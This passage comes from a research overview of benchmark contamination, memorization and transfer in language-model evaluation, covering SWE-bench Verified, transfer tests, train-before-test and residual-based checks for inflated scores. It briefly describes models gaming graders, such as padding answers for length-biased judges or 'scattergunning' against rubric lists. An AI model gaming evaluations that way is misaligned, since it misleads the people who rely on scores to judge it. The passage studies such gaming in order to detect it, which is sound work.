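On ZebraLogic itself, by contrast, exact copies helped on both halves, but equivalents barely helped, and the most heavily changed equivalents lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. The half left out wasn't really new, though. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

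The clearest example of ordinary memorization was on MBPP. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by about 17 points on the half of the benchmark used for training and by only 2 on the other half, so a test on held-out items would have shown that most of the gain was memorization. Training on equivalent versions of the items had a smaller effect on the half used but raised accuracy on the other half by 7 points.

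They also raised accuracy by almost 12 points on HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks. This was more than the gain on MBPP, so it doesn't fit the definition of shallow generalization. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, suggests that the equivalents were varied enough to require some generalization. Chance may also have contributed, since the increase is only about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent.

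### A more realistic amount of contamination

These experiments trained the model only on benchmark material, which isn't how contamination normally happens, so Spiesberger and colleagues mixed equivalents into ordinary training data. From their search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary examples with four equivalents for each of 125 MuSR puzzles.

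After ten passes through this data, three models from the Olmo and Qwen families scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the version trained on clean data getting worse, as its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during the last five passes.

MuSR equivalents made up 5% of the training set in this experiment. That rate is realistic for simple Python exercises, but it may be much too high for MuSR, because the search found no MuSR equivalents in Olmo 3's data. The result shows that contamination at this level can raise scores on held-out items, not that it has raised existing models' MuSR scores by 10 points.

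### When the training and test questions are too alike

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a way to check whether a benchmark's held-out questions are different enough from its training questions to be a useful test. They train one copy of a model on the training questions and another on the test questions, then compare both copies on the test questions. Their *Oracle Performance Gap* is

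(A_test − A_train) / A_test

where A_test is the accuracy of the copy trained on the test questions and A_train that of the other copy.

With reinforcement learning, the gap was close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 68.8% to 74.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH whether it trained on the test questions or the training questions. With supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the copy trained on the test questions scored 64.2%, and the copy trained on worked solutions to the training questions scored 42.0%, which is 35% lower. Both copies scored below the original model.

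Chen and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen questions from the same benchmark is no longer enough to establish generalization after reinforcement learning. That is reasonable, but a gap of zero doesn't show that the gain is shallow. The copy trained on the test questions still got a quarter of them wrong, so it hadn't memorized all the answers. Reinforcement learning may have taught both copies the same useful skill, which could be narrow or broad.

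To test how well such gains carry over to less similar problems, researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets that were increasingly different from the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, but the gain shrank with each set and became a loss of 2.5 points on the least similar. Each set had only 80 problems, so the loss could easily be due to chance. The steady decline is more convincing, especially since a smaller model showed the same pattern.

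They also altered mathematics problems by replacing a familiar rule with an invented one, such as a different order of operations. A reinforcement-trained model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. In one example, it ignored the new rule and used the usual order. Unfamiliar rules also make problems harder, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorized particular problems. Without the base model's scores on the altered problems, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the model more or less able to follow new rules.

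### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty tests can together make a benchmark useless for comparing the best models. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must repair code from a public Python project so that it passes tests the model can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

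OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to find out what they had memorized about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description. Gemini reproduced the official repair for one task from its identification number alone. This is strong evidence that the models' training data included some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to each model's score.

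OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests checked for details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

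These faults make scores understate capability, because a model can repair the bug correctly and still fail. They affect about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, even if the tasks outside the review have none. Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Exposure in training especially helps on tasks with unfair tests. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly mention. GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter in a later version. A more capable programmer who had never seen the project might have failed.

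If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty tasks on average. It may have remembered some of the hidden requirements and worked out others from the surrounding code.

Anthropic tested whether memorization could explain the model's lead over earlier Claude models. A Claude-based auditor compared each repair with the official one and estimated the probability that the repair was memorized. Anthropic then removed every task on which this probability exceeded a threshold for any of the models. The main threshold removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so memorizing whole repairs probably doesn't explain most of it. The auditor could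 still miss cases where a model has memorized only a required name and writes the rest of the repair.

Blocking internet access and deleting each project's later history, as Epoch AI does, can't remove anything the model learned in training.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its checks found less contamination there. In eight months, the best pass rate on that benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to July 8, 2026. Many of the faults again caused correct repairs to fail. For 9.4% of the tasks, however, reviewers judged the main problem to be tests that covered too little of the requested work. Incomplete repairs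 could pass these tests, so the benchmark understated capability on some tasks and overstated it on others.

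## Testing whether a gain carries over to other tasks

New items in the style of SWE-bench can show whether a model has become better at repairing bugs in Python projects, but not whether it has become a better programmer. Testing that requires tasks the training didn't cover. In a *transfer test*, evaluators make one change to a model's training and score the model before and after on the trained task and several untrained ones. The untrained tasks should get steadily less like the trained one. For a model trained on Python repairs, they might be repairing bugs in unfamiliar projects, then writing tests, then answering science questions.

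Because both sides of the comparison use the same model, differences in developer, starting data and model size can't explain the result. But as the experiments with random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math showed, evaluators may also need to train a second copy of the model for just as long with an uninformative reward.

### How far away to test

How much the test tasks should differ from the training tasks depends on the claim. If developers claim that their model is better at repairing Python projects, they need only test it on projects it hasn't seen, and an unchanged score on legal questions doesn't count against them. If they claim that it is a better programmer, they need to test it on other kinds of programming. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it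 does). A claim about reasoning in general needs tests outside programming.

A real skill may not transfer to other tasks, just as a student who learns long division usually gets no better at geometry. If two benchmarks use judges that favor long answers, a model that learns to pad its answers on one will score higher on both, even though padding is a shortcut and not a skill. Evaluators can guard against this by scoring the untrained tasks differently, for example with expert review if the training used a test suite.

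### Coding models trained for SWE-bench

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested transfer within a single project. They chose Django, a Python web framework that accounts for 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and built three tests of 359 items each. Depending on the test, the model has to write a method (a function in a class) from its description, complete one from its first half, or find and repair a corrupted one using an error report. Django's own test suite checks the answers. To test transfer to less similar tasks, they used 341 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench.

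They ran these tests on seven public models that developers had trained on records of agents resolving issues like those in SWE-bench. Compared with the models they started from, the trained models changed as follows:

| Test | Models that improved | Median change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 of 7 | +27.4 |
| Writing a method | 6 of 7 | +2.5 |
| Completing a method | 1 of 7 | −5.0 |
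| Repairing a method | 1 of 7 | −6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 of 7 | −0.9 |

Performance improved in 10 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench and declined in the other 18. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training made the models more specialized without making them better at coding in general.

The small gains in writing methods are weak evidence of transfer. Four of the seven models share a base model, so if that base model happened to do badly on these items, all four would appear to improve. Some of the large declines are also weak evidence about coding ability. One model fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on writing methods, and it was one of two that sometimes failed to follow the instructions. Excluding those two models leaves 9 improvements and 11 declines, which looks more like no transfer than harm.

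The Django tests also leave out part of what SWE-bench requires. A SWE-bench agent has to search a project and use tools, whereas these tests supply the right file and ask for a single answer, so they can't measure whether a model has become better at searching. The results are good evidence against the claim that these models write better code, but the models may still have learned a real skill, such as searching a project.

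Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on one Django task at a time. The models improved by 5 to 23 points on new items from the trained task, even though these items came from classes unrelated to those in training. On the other tests, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. Training the larger model on repairs raised its score for writing methods by 5.0 points, not far below the 7.0 points it gained from training on writing methods. But training it on writing methods lowered its repair score by 4.5 points, so a gain that carries over from one task to another doesn't necessarily carry over in the other direction.

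### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked a broader question about more than 20 open models trained to reason. They grouped their benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, code and planning) and non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage). For each benchmark, they calculated

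relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

and then defined a *transferability index* for each group outside mathematics:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that a model improved on that group of tasks as well as on mathematics. Of the 15 models with a listed index, 14 have a positive one for other reasoning tasks. For non-reasoning tasks, however, the index is negative for all nine models fine-tuned on worked solutions and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning.

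That comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from versions without that training.

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which included its written reasoning. The other copy wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. The average scores, in percent, were:

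| Benchmarks | Before | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but on non-reasoning tasks the one trained with reinforcement learning improved (a reported index of +29.3) while the fine-tuned one got worse (−41.2). For other reasoning tasks, the reported values are 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for fine-tuning, but recalculating them from the listed scores gives about 84 and 86, which would put fine-tuning slightly ahead.

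The index can mislead because it uses relative gains. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, but a rise from 70% to 80% counts as 14%. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a set of planning questions, and both trained copies scored above 65%. This benchmark accounts for most of the index for other reasoning. Without ACPBench, that index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for fine-tuning.

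The ACPBench questions were multiple choice, so the base model's 10.7% is probably worse than guessing. It may often have failed to answer in the required form, so part of the gain may have come from learning that form. The fine-tuned copy may have lost the required form on HaluEval, where a model has to tell factual text from invented text. The score there fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, which is too low for a model that is merely bad at the task. A transfer table should report the score on each benchmark in points, and evaluators should read some of the answers behind any extreme change.

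### Why reinforcement learning transferred better

The reinforcement-learning copy stayed closer to the base model than another copy fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning. On MATH-500, its KL divergence from the base model was 0.084, compared with 0.372 for the fine-tuned copy. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. The training had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the difference.

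One example suggests how fine-tuning harmed the model. Huan and colleagues asked for a short resignation email and counted the words and word fragments that each trained copy ranked differently from the base model. The count was 14 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning and 158 for the copy fine-tuned on long reasoning. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit an attempt at a hard mathematics problem but not an email.

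A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes transfer to training on the model's own fresh outputs, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised learning. This is consistent with *Retaining by Doing*. Shenfeld and colleagues add that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task. Developers could therefore use that divergence as a warning of forgetting before they run many other tests.

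Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that fine-tuning with a smaller learning rate, meaning smaller updates at each step, greatly reduced the losses in general capabilities while keeping similar gains on the target task. The controlled comparison used a learning rate 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. The two methods use their updates differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but fine-tuning at a lower rate might have caused much smaller losses.

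Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, didn't find the same contrast. They compared nearly 30 models with their versions before training and saw similar patterns of forgetting after reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Both kinds of training usually brought base models large gains in mathematics and logic, with little forgetting except on questions about culture and general knowledge. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few example questions to show the answer format, which should have kept some gains in format from looking like gains in ability. But their models were less closely matched than the two Qwen copies, so they could have missed a difference between the methods.

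### Training on professional tasks

Mercor, a company that sells training data, has published a result more favorable to transfer. Its benchmark APEX-Agents contains 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, set in simulated workplaces (Epoch AI, *APEX-Agents*). *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Applied Compute trained the open model GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 similar cases from Mercor. The resulting model, AC-Small, rose from 17th to 4th on the benchmark's leaderboard.

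*Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) then reports how both versions scored on other benchmarks. On GDPval, which compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, the share of wins and ties rose from 55.0% to 62.7%. On Toolathalon, which tests the use of 604 software tools, the score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. On APEX, which supplies the necessary files and requires no tools, it rose from 52.5% to 58.2%. Scores on GPQA and HLE, two sets of difficult academic questions, stayed flat.

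This pattern suggests that the model got better at doing professional work without learning much new academic knowledge. The GDPval result comes from a single run. If that run covered five tasks per occupation (220 in all), the 7.7-point gain would be about 1.6 standard errors, treating the two scores as independent. The Toolathalon and APEX results are averages over several runs, and the agreement between the three benchmarks makes chance a less likely explanation.

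GDPval and APEX-Agents are only moderately different. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in both as well defined and relatively self-contained.

The APEX results in individual fields are more surprising. AC-Small improved most in medicine, which wasn't in its training data, and did slightly worse in finance, which was. Robinson attributes the medical gain to better working habits. In one diagnostic task, GLM-4.7 recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies and left out some of the veins that needed scanning, while AC-Small included these details and got full marks.

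Those details mattered clinically, so that answer really was better. But a model trained against lists of grading criteria may also learn to mention everything that could be on them, which would raise its scores in any field with similar grading. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a language-model judge grades APEX-Agents against such a list, written by experts. Mercor (2026) later changed the judge so that it would grade correctly when models engage in "scattergunning", which presumably means offering many possible answers in the hope that one will match. Evaluators could test for this by also counting the wrong and unnecessary statements in the medical answers. On GDPval, where graders compare whole pieces of work, extra statements should be less useful.

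Mercor supplied the training data, owns APEX and reports the results itself, so it stands to benefit from finding transfer. But it doesn't own GDPval or Toolathalon, and an outside group could repeat those tests.

AC-Small may have transferred better than the SWE-bench models because its training covered several professions and types of software. Developers can also train for transfer directly. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) break records of coding agents' work into small components to find skills that many tasks share, then design training tasks to teach those skills.

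### The variety of the training data

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, tested whether a period of narrow training leaves a lasting mark on a model. They trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from scratch under four conditions:

- **Varied data** throughout, as the baseline.
- **High learning rate**, with the same data as the baseline but a learning rate that stayed high.
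- **Repeated data**, in which the first half of training used only a tenth of the baseline's texts, ten times each.
- **Simplified data**, in which another model had rewritten the texts for the first half with more common words and more standard forms, for instance by converting programs into a single language.

In the last two conditions, the second half of training used the same varied data as the baseline.

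Zou and colleagues then calculated a statistic for each of the models' weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. Other researchers have linked this statistic to how well a model generalizes. By the end, it was in the healthy range for 78.6% of the matrices with varied data, 81.3% with repeated data and 77.2% with simplified data. They conclude that a model can recover from repetition, but that losing variety does more lasting damage.

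The difference behind this conclusion is tiny. The percentages fit a total of 224 matrices, so the gap between varied and simplified data is three matrices. With the high learning rate, the figure was 61.2%, even though the data was the same. Zou and colleagues also found irregularities in the deeper layers of the model trained on simplified data, which is somewhat stronger evidence. But their main comparison of the four models is of their weights, not their task performance. Narrow data could plausibly make gains less likely to transfer, and scoring all four models on the same range of tasks would test this directly.

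Zou and colleagues also compare released models, and the gap between two models can vary widely even across similar tasks. AndesVL-4B almost matches Qwen3-VL-4B on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images (73.3 against 73.7), but scores far lower on the similar MathVision (27.1 against 51.6). These models differ in many ways besides the variety of their data, and the researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

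### Reading a transfer table

Suppose developers train a coding model to repair Python projects and claim that it is now a better programmer. They test it on the same items before and after, and count how many answers changed in each direction. These are invented results:

| Test | Items | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New repairs, same benchmark | 400 | 40% | 60% | 96 | 16 | +20 ± 2.4 |
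| Repairs in unfamiliar projects | 400 | 38% | 50% | 68 | 20 | +12 ± 2.3 |
| Writing tests | 100 | 45% | 49% | 12 | 8 | +4 ± 4.5 |
| Questions about code | 200 | 95% | 96% | 4 | 2 | +1 ± 1.2 |
| Code review in a fixed format | 200 | 60% | 32% | 8 | 64 | −28 ± 3.8 |
| Science, four options | 400 | 70% | 69% | 36 | 40 | −1 ± 2.2 |

If g answers changed from wrong to right and l from right to wrong, out of n, then

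change = (g − l) / n

standard error = √( ((g + l)/n − change²) / n )

The gain on unfamiliar projects is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is good evidence that the model got better at repairing Python projects outside the benchmark. As with public and hidden test suites, the gains on the benchmark and on unfamiliar projects need not be on the same scale.

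The test-writing result is too imprecise to settle the wider claim. The range within two standard errors of it runs from a 5-point loss to a 13-point gain, so the improvement may not have carried over to test writing at all, or may have carried over as much as it did to unfamiliar projects. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 900 items.

The questions about code were too easy. The model could have gained at most 5 points, so even strong transfer would have been hard to detect. A harder set, on which the model starts near 50%, would be more informative. Tests can also be too hard, as TrueDetective may have been for Olmo 3.

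The code review score dropped enough that the developers should find out why before calling it lost ability. They should check whether the model still finds the problems but reports them in the wrong format. If so, a few examples in the prompt may restore most of the score. The drop still matters to a company whose software depends on the correct format.

The science score barely moved, but 76 answers changed. Harmon and colleagues count the changes in each direction separately, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They also subtract the changes that lucky guesses would produce. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, the expected share of answers that go from right to wrong by chance is

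(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Here that is 0.30 / 3 × 0.31, or about 3%. Subtracting it from the observed 10% leaves about 7% of the questions that look like real losses. The same correction leaves about 6% as real gains. Some of the lost answers may still be in the model but harder to bring out with this prompt.

A model's answers can also change at random, and this correction doesn't remove those changes. Running the original model twice on the same questions shows how many answers change without any training. If about 70 change, most of the 76 changes are probably noise.

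The developers should also choose the tests before they see the results. If they run 20 unrelated tests and the gain doesn't carry over to any of them, we would still expect about one to show a change of at least two standard errors, up or down, by chance. A developer who could choose afterwards might report only that one.

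## Comparing many models when their preparation for the benchmark differs

Transfer tests need the same model before and after training. Someone choosing between models from several developers usually has only the published scores. Each score depends on both what the model can do and how well its developer prepared it for that benchmark, and developers rarely disclose that preparation.

Suppose a benchmark offers four possible answers to each question. A model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and it picks the right letter for a share f of those. It guesses on the rest, so its expected score is

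score = 0.25 + 0.75 · k · f

Suppose each question on a multiple-choice test has four options, and models guess at random when they don't know the answer or can't match it to its letter. A model that knows 60% of the answers and always matches them to the right letter would score 70% on average. So would a model that knows 80% of the answers but matches them to the right letter only three-quarters of the time. We can't tell from the score alone which kind of model we have.

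### How much preparation can add

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much preparation affects comparisons between models. A developer can train on the test task by, for example, adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining data or choosing the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons when some developers do more of it than others.

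They tested 56 open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

accuracy = chance level + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the lead of newer models at equal computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

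The researchers then trained every model on the same extra data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, newer models no longer did better than older ones that used the same amount of computation. The difference was only about half a point on either benchmark and was not statistically significant. Newer models could still score higher by using more computation.

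After the extra training, the models' scores still differed widely, and computation explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K, so the gap did not close because every model had reached the same ceiling. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created a similar gap on purpose by training copies of the older models on the test task. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data removed the lead.

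In another experiment, the newer models' lead depended on the question format. MMLU lists the possible answers and asks for a letter. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators usually don't show the options and instead check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's format. Scoring MMLU by continuations removed the lead there. At equal computation, then, the newer models were better at multiple choice but apparently didn't know more. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so contamination is unlikely to be the main explanation.

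If we want MMLU to measure knowledge, most of the newer models' lead on it was gaming. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics, so the older models may have caught up by learning real skills that the newer ones already had. The results after equal training suggest that the newer models' lead came from task-specific training, but they don't show whether that training improved the abilities we want to measure.

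Differences in preparation can also make a model look as if it lacks an ability. No model in the Pythia family scored better than chance on either benchmark, while the Qwen 1.5 models did well. After equal training, the two families improved at about the same rate as computation increased.

The correction doesn't always eliminate the newer models' lead. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the lead shrank only from 3.6 points to 2.4. The extra training had mostly used four-option questions, and when the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead shrank from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The method therefore needs training data that closely resembles the test, and enough of it that adding more would make little difference. Some of the remaining lead on MMLU-Pro could also be real.

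### Training every model before testing it

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned this correction into a general way of comparing models. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and then ranked the models on every benchmark.

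To see how well two benchmarks agree about the ranking, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of 276 pairs of benchmarks.

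The earlier formula shows how equal preparation can reverse a ranking. These two invented models take the same four-option test:

| Model | Answers known (k) | Right letter when known (f) | Score before | Score after equal training (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 61% | 85% |

The training doesn't raise Model A's score because A had already practiced the format. It raises Model B's score by 24 points, as B already knew more than A before the training. If the evaluators stopped training B when its f had reached only 70%, B would score 67% and still look worse than A.

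Real models can also switch order after the extra training. On Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, Qwen1.5-14B rose from 50th to 14th, while Pythia-12B fell from 23rd to 33rd.

After the extra training, a single dimension also accounted for more of the variation in scores between models. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then further sums that account for the remaining variance. The first component explained 70% of the variance before the training and 86% after it. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%.

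Much of this agreement comes from differences in model size. The largest models in the study had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and large models beat small ones on almost any benchmark. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, train-before-test raised the average τ only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked roughly 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement is noise, since similar models have similar scores. But buyers often choose between models of similar size, and train-before-test helps much less with that choice than the overall figures suggest.

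### Whether users need to know a model's potential

Zhang and colleagues call what they measure a model's *potential*. They recommend reporting it alongside ordinary scores, which show how well a model works as it is.

A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should care about potential. Someone who will use a finished chatbot without changing it should care more about how it performs now, since the developer's preparation is part of the product. If that person needs multiple-choice questions answered, model A is the better choice. If they will ask questions in their own words, B may be better because it knows more, but this depends on how well B expresses its knowledge in ordinary conversation, which neither column of scores in the table measures.

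Potential also depends on the kind of training. As the two OLMo-2 snapshots showed, models with equal scores can gain very different amounts from the same reinforcement learning. A ranking made after light fine-tuning may not hold after a long reinforcement-learning run.

Train-before-test can also hide real improvement. If a developer spends months teaching its model mathematics, and evaluators then teach every model the same mathematics, much of the developer's advantage may disappear from the comparison, even though its customers would still get a better model. Train-before-test is therefore good for choosing a model to adapt, and it gives developers less reason to prepare for one test, but it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer's training improved its model.

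Evaluators also can't always fine-tune every model on a benchmark's training data before comparing them. Many newer benchmarks have no training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Showing each model five solved examples in the prompt is a weaker substitute that works with closed models. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61.

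### What many benchmarks have in common

If nobody can retrain the models, evaluators can still look for scores that don't fit the rest of a model's results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the statistics behind this approach.

Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. For models with several reasoning settings, it kept the best score. It filled in missing scores using the five nearest neighbors, then ran a principal component analysis. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on everything from science questions to programming. Filling in missing scores from similar models may make the data look more orderly than it is.

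Other analyses attribute a larger share of the variance to the common factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The shares aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the choice of models, benchmarks and statistical method.

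To judge whether the smaller components were real, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the second component was borderline significant. It was high for models that did well at computer use and other agentic tasks but relatively badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

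This looks more like a specialty than gaming. The pattern appears in several agentic benchmarks, so leaked questions from one of them couldn't explain it. It also fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. But general practice at the kind of task these benchmarks use could produce the same pattern.

### Using residuals to find suspicious scores

Epoch AI also combines benchmark results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model with a given index. The *residual* is

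residual = actual score − expected score

If a model's index implies a score of 62% on a benchmark and the model scores 74%, its residual is +12 points. Evaluators checking a suspicious score should calculate the index without that benchmark, because an inflated score would otherwise raise the expected score too.

Whether 12 points is unusual depends on how accurate such predictions normally are. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured this on 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks represent professional or agentic work, and Zhu predicted each of these from the other eleven. Predictions based on a single average of the other scores had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations.

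If scores on the benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an error of about 9.5 points. A residual of 12 points is then unremarkable, and a boost of 7 points, like the newer models' lead on MMLU, would be too small to distinguish from prediction error. Using three factors instead of one average reduced the typical error only slightly, to 0.43 standard deviations. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average.

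Searching a large table also produces false alarms. Testing 50 models on 20 benchmarks gives 1,000 residuals. If they follow a bell curve, about 45 will be more than two standard deviations from zero by chance.

A large residual is therefore a reason to investigate, not evidence of gaming. The possible explanations predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation of a high score | New items from the same benchmark | Other benchmarks of the same skill, in other formats | After equal training for all models |
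|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized test answers | Advantage disappears | No advantage | Advantage mostly remains |
| Practice with the format | Advantage remains | Little or no advantage | Advantage disappears |
| Real specialty | Advantage remains | Advantage remains | Advantage may shrink or remain |

Giving every model the same training doesn't remove the advantage of memorized answers, because the other models still don't have those answers. It can also shrink a lead that comes from a real specialty, as it may have done on GSM8K. Tests in other formats are therefore a better way to tell whether a model has a real specialty or has only practiced the benchmark's format.

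### General capability or general preparation

A model with no large residuals may still have inflated scores. If a developer's practice material adds ten points on every popular benchmark, the model's index rises too, and its residuals stay near zero. When developers differ in how much they prepare their models this way, the common factor partly reflects preparation, even though it can look like general capability.

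Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on all tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The transfer tests in the previous section are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the truth is somewhere between the two.

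Researchers have tried to find out what the common factor represents by relating it to models' size and release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that on one leaderboard of open models the factor mostly represents model size. Developers often don't publish the size of leading models, so Zhu used release date instead, which explained about half of the variation in the factor. Adjusting every score for release date lowered the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

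Even a precise estimate wouldn't separate capability from preparation, because newer models tend to have more of both. Zhu similarly notes that the adjustment removes real progress along with any other effect of time.

The first component's larger share of variance under train-before-test isn't decisive either. Suppose the component accounts for 70 of 100 units of variance before equal training and 43 of 50 afterwards. Its share has risen from 70% to 86%, but its variance has fallen by 27 units, and those units could have reflected differences in preparation.

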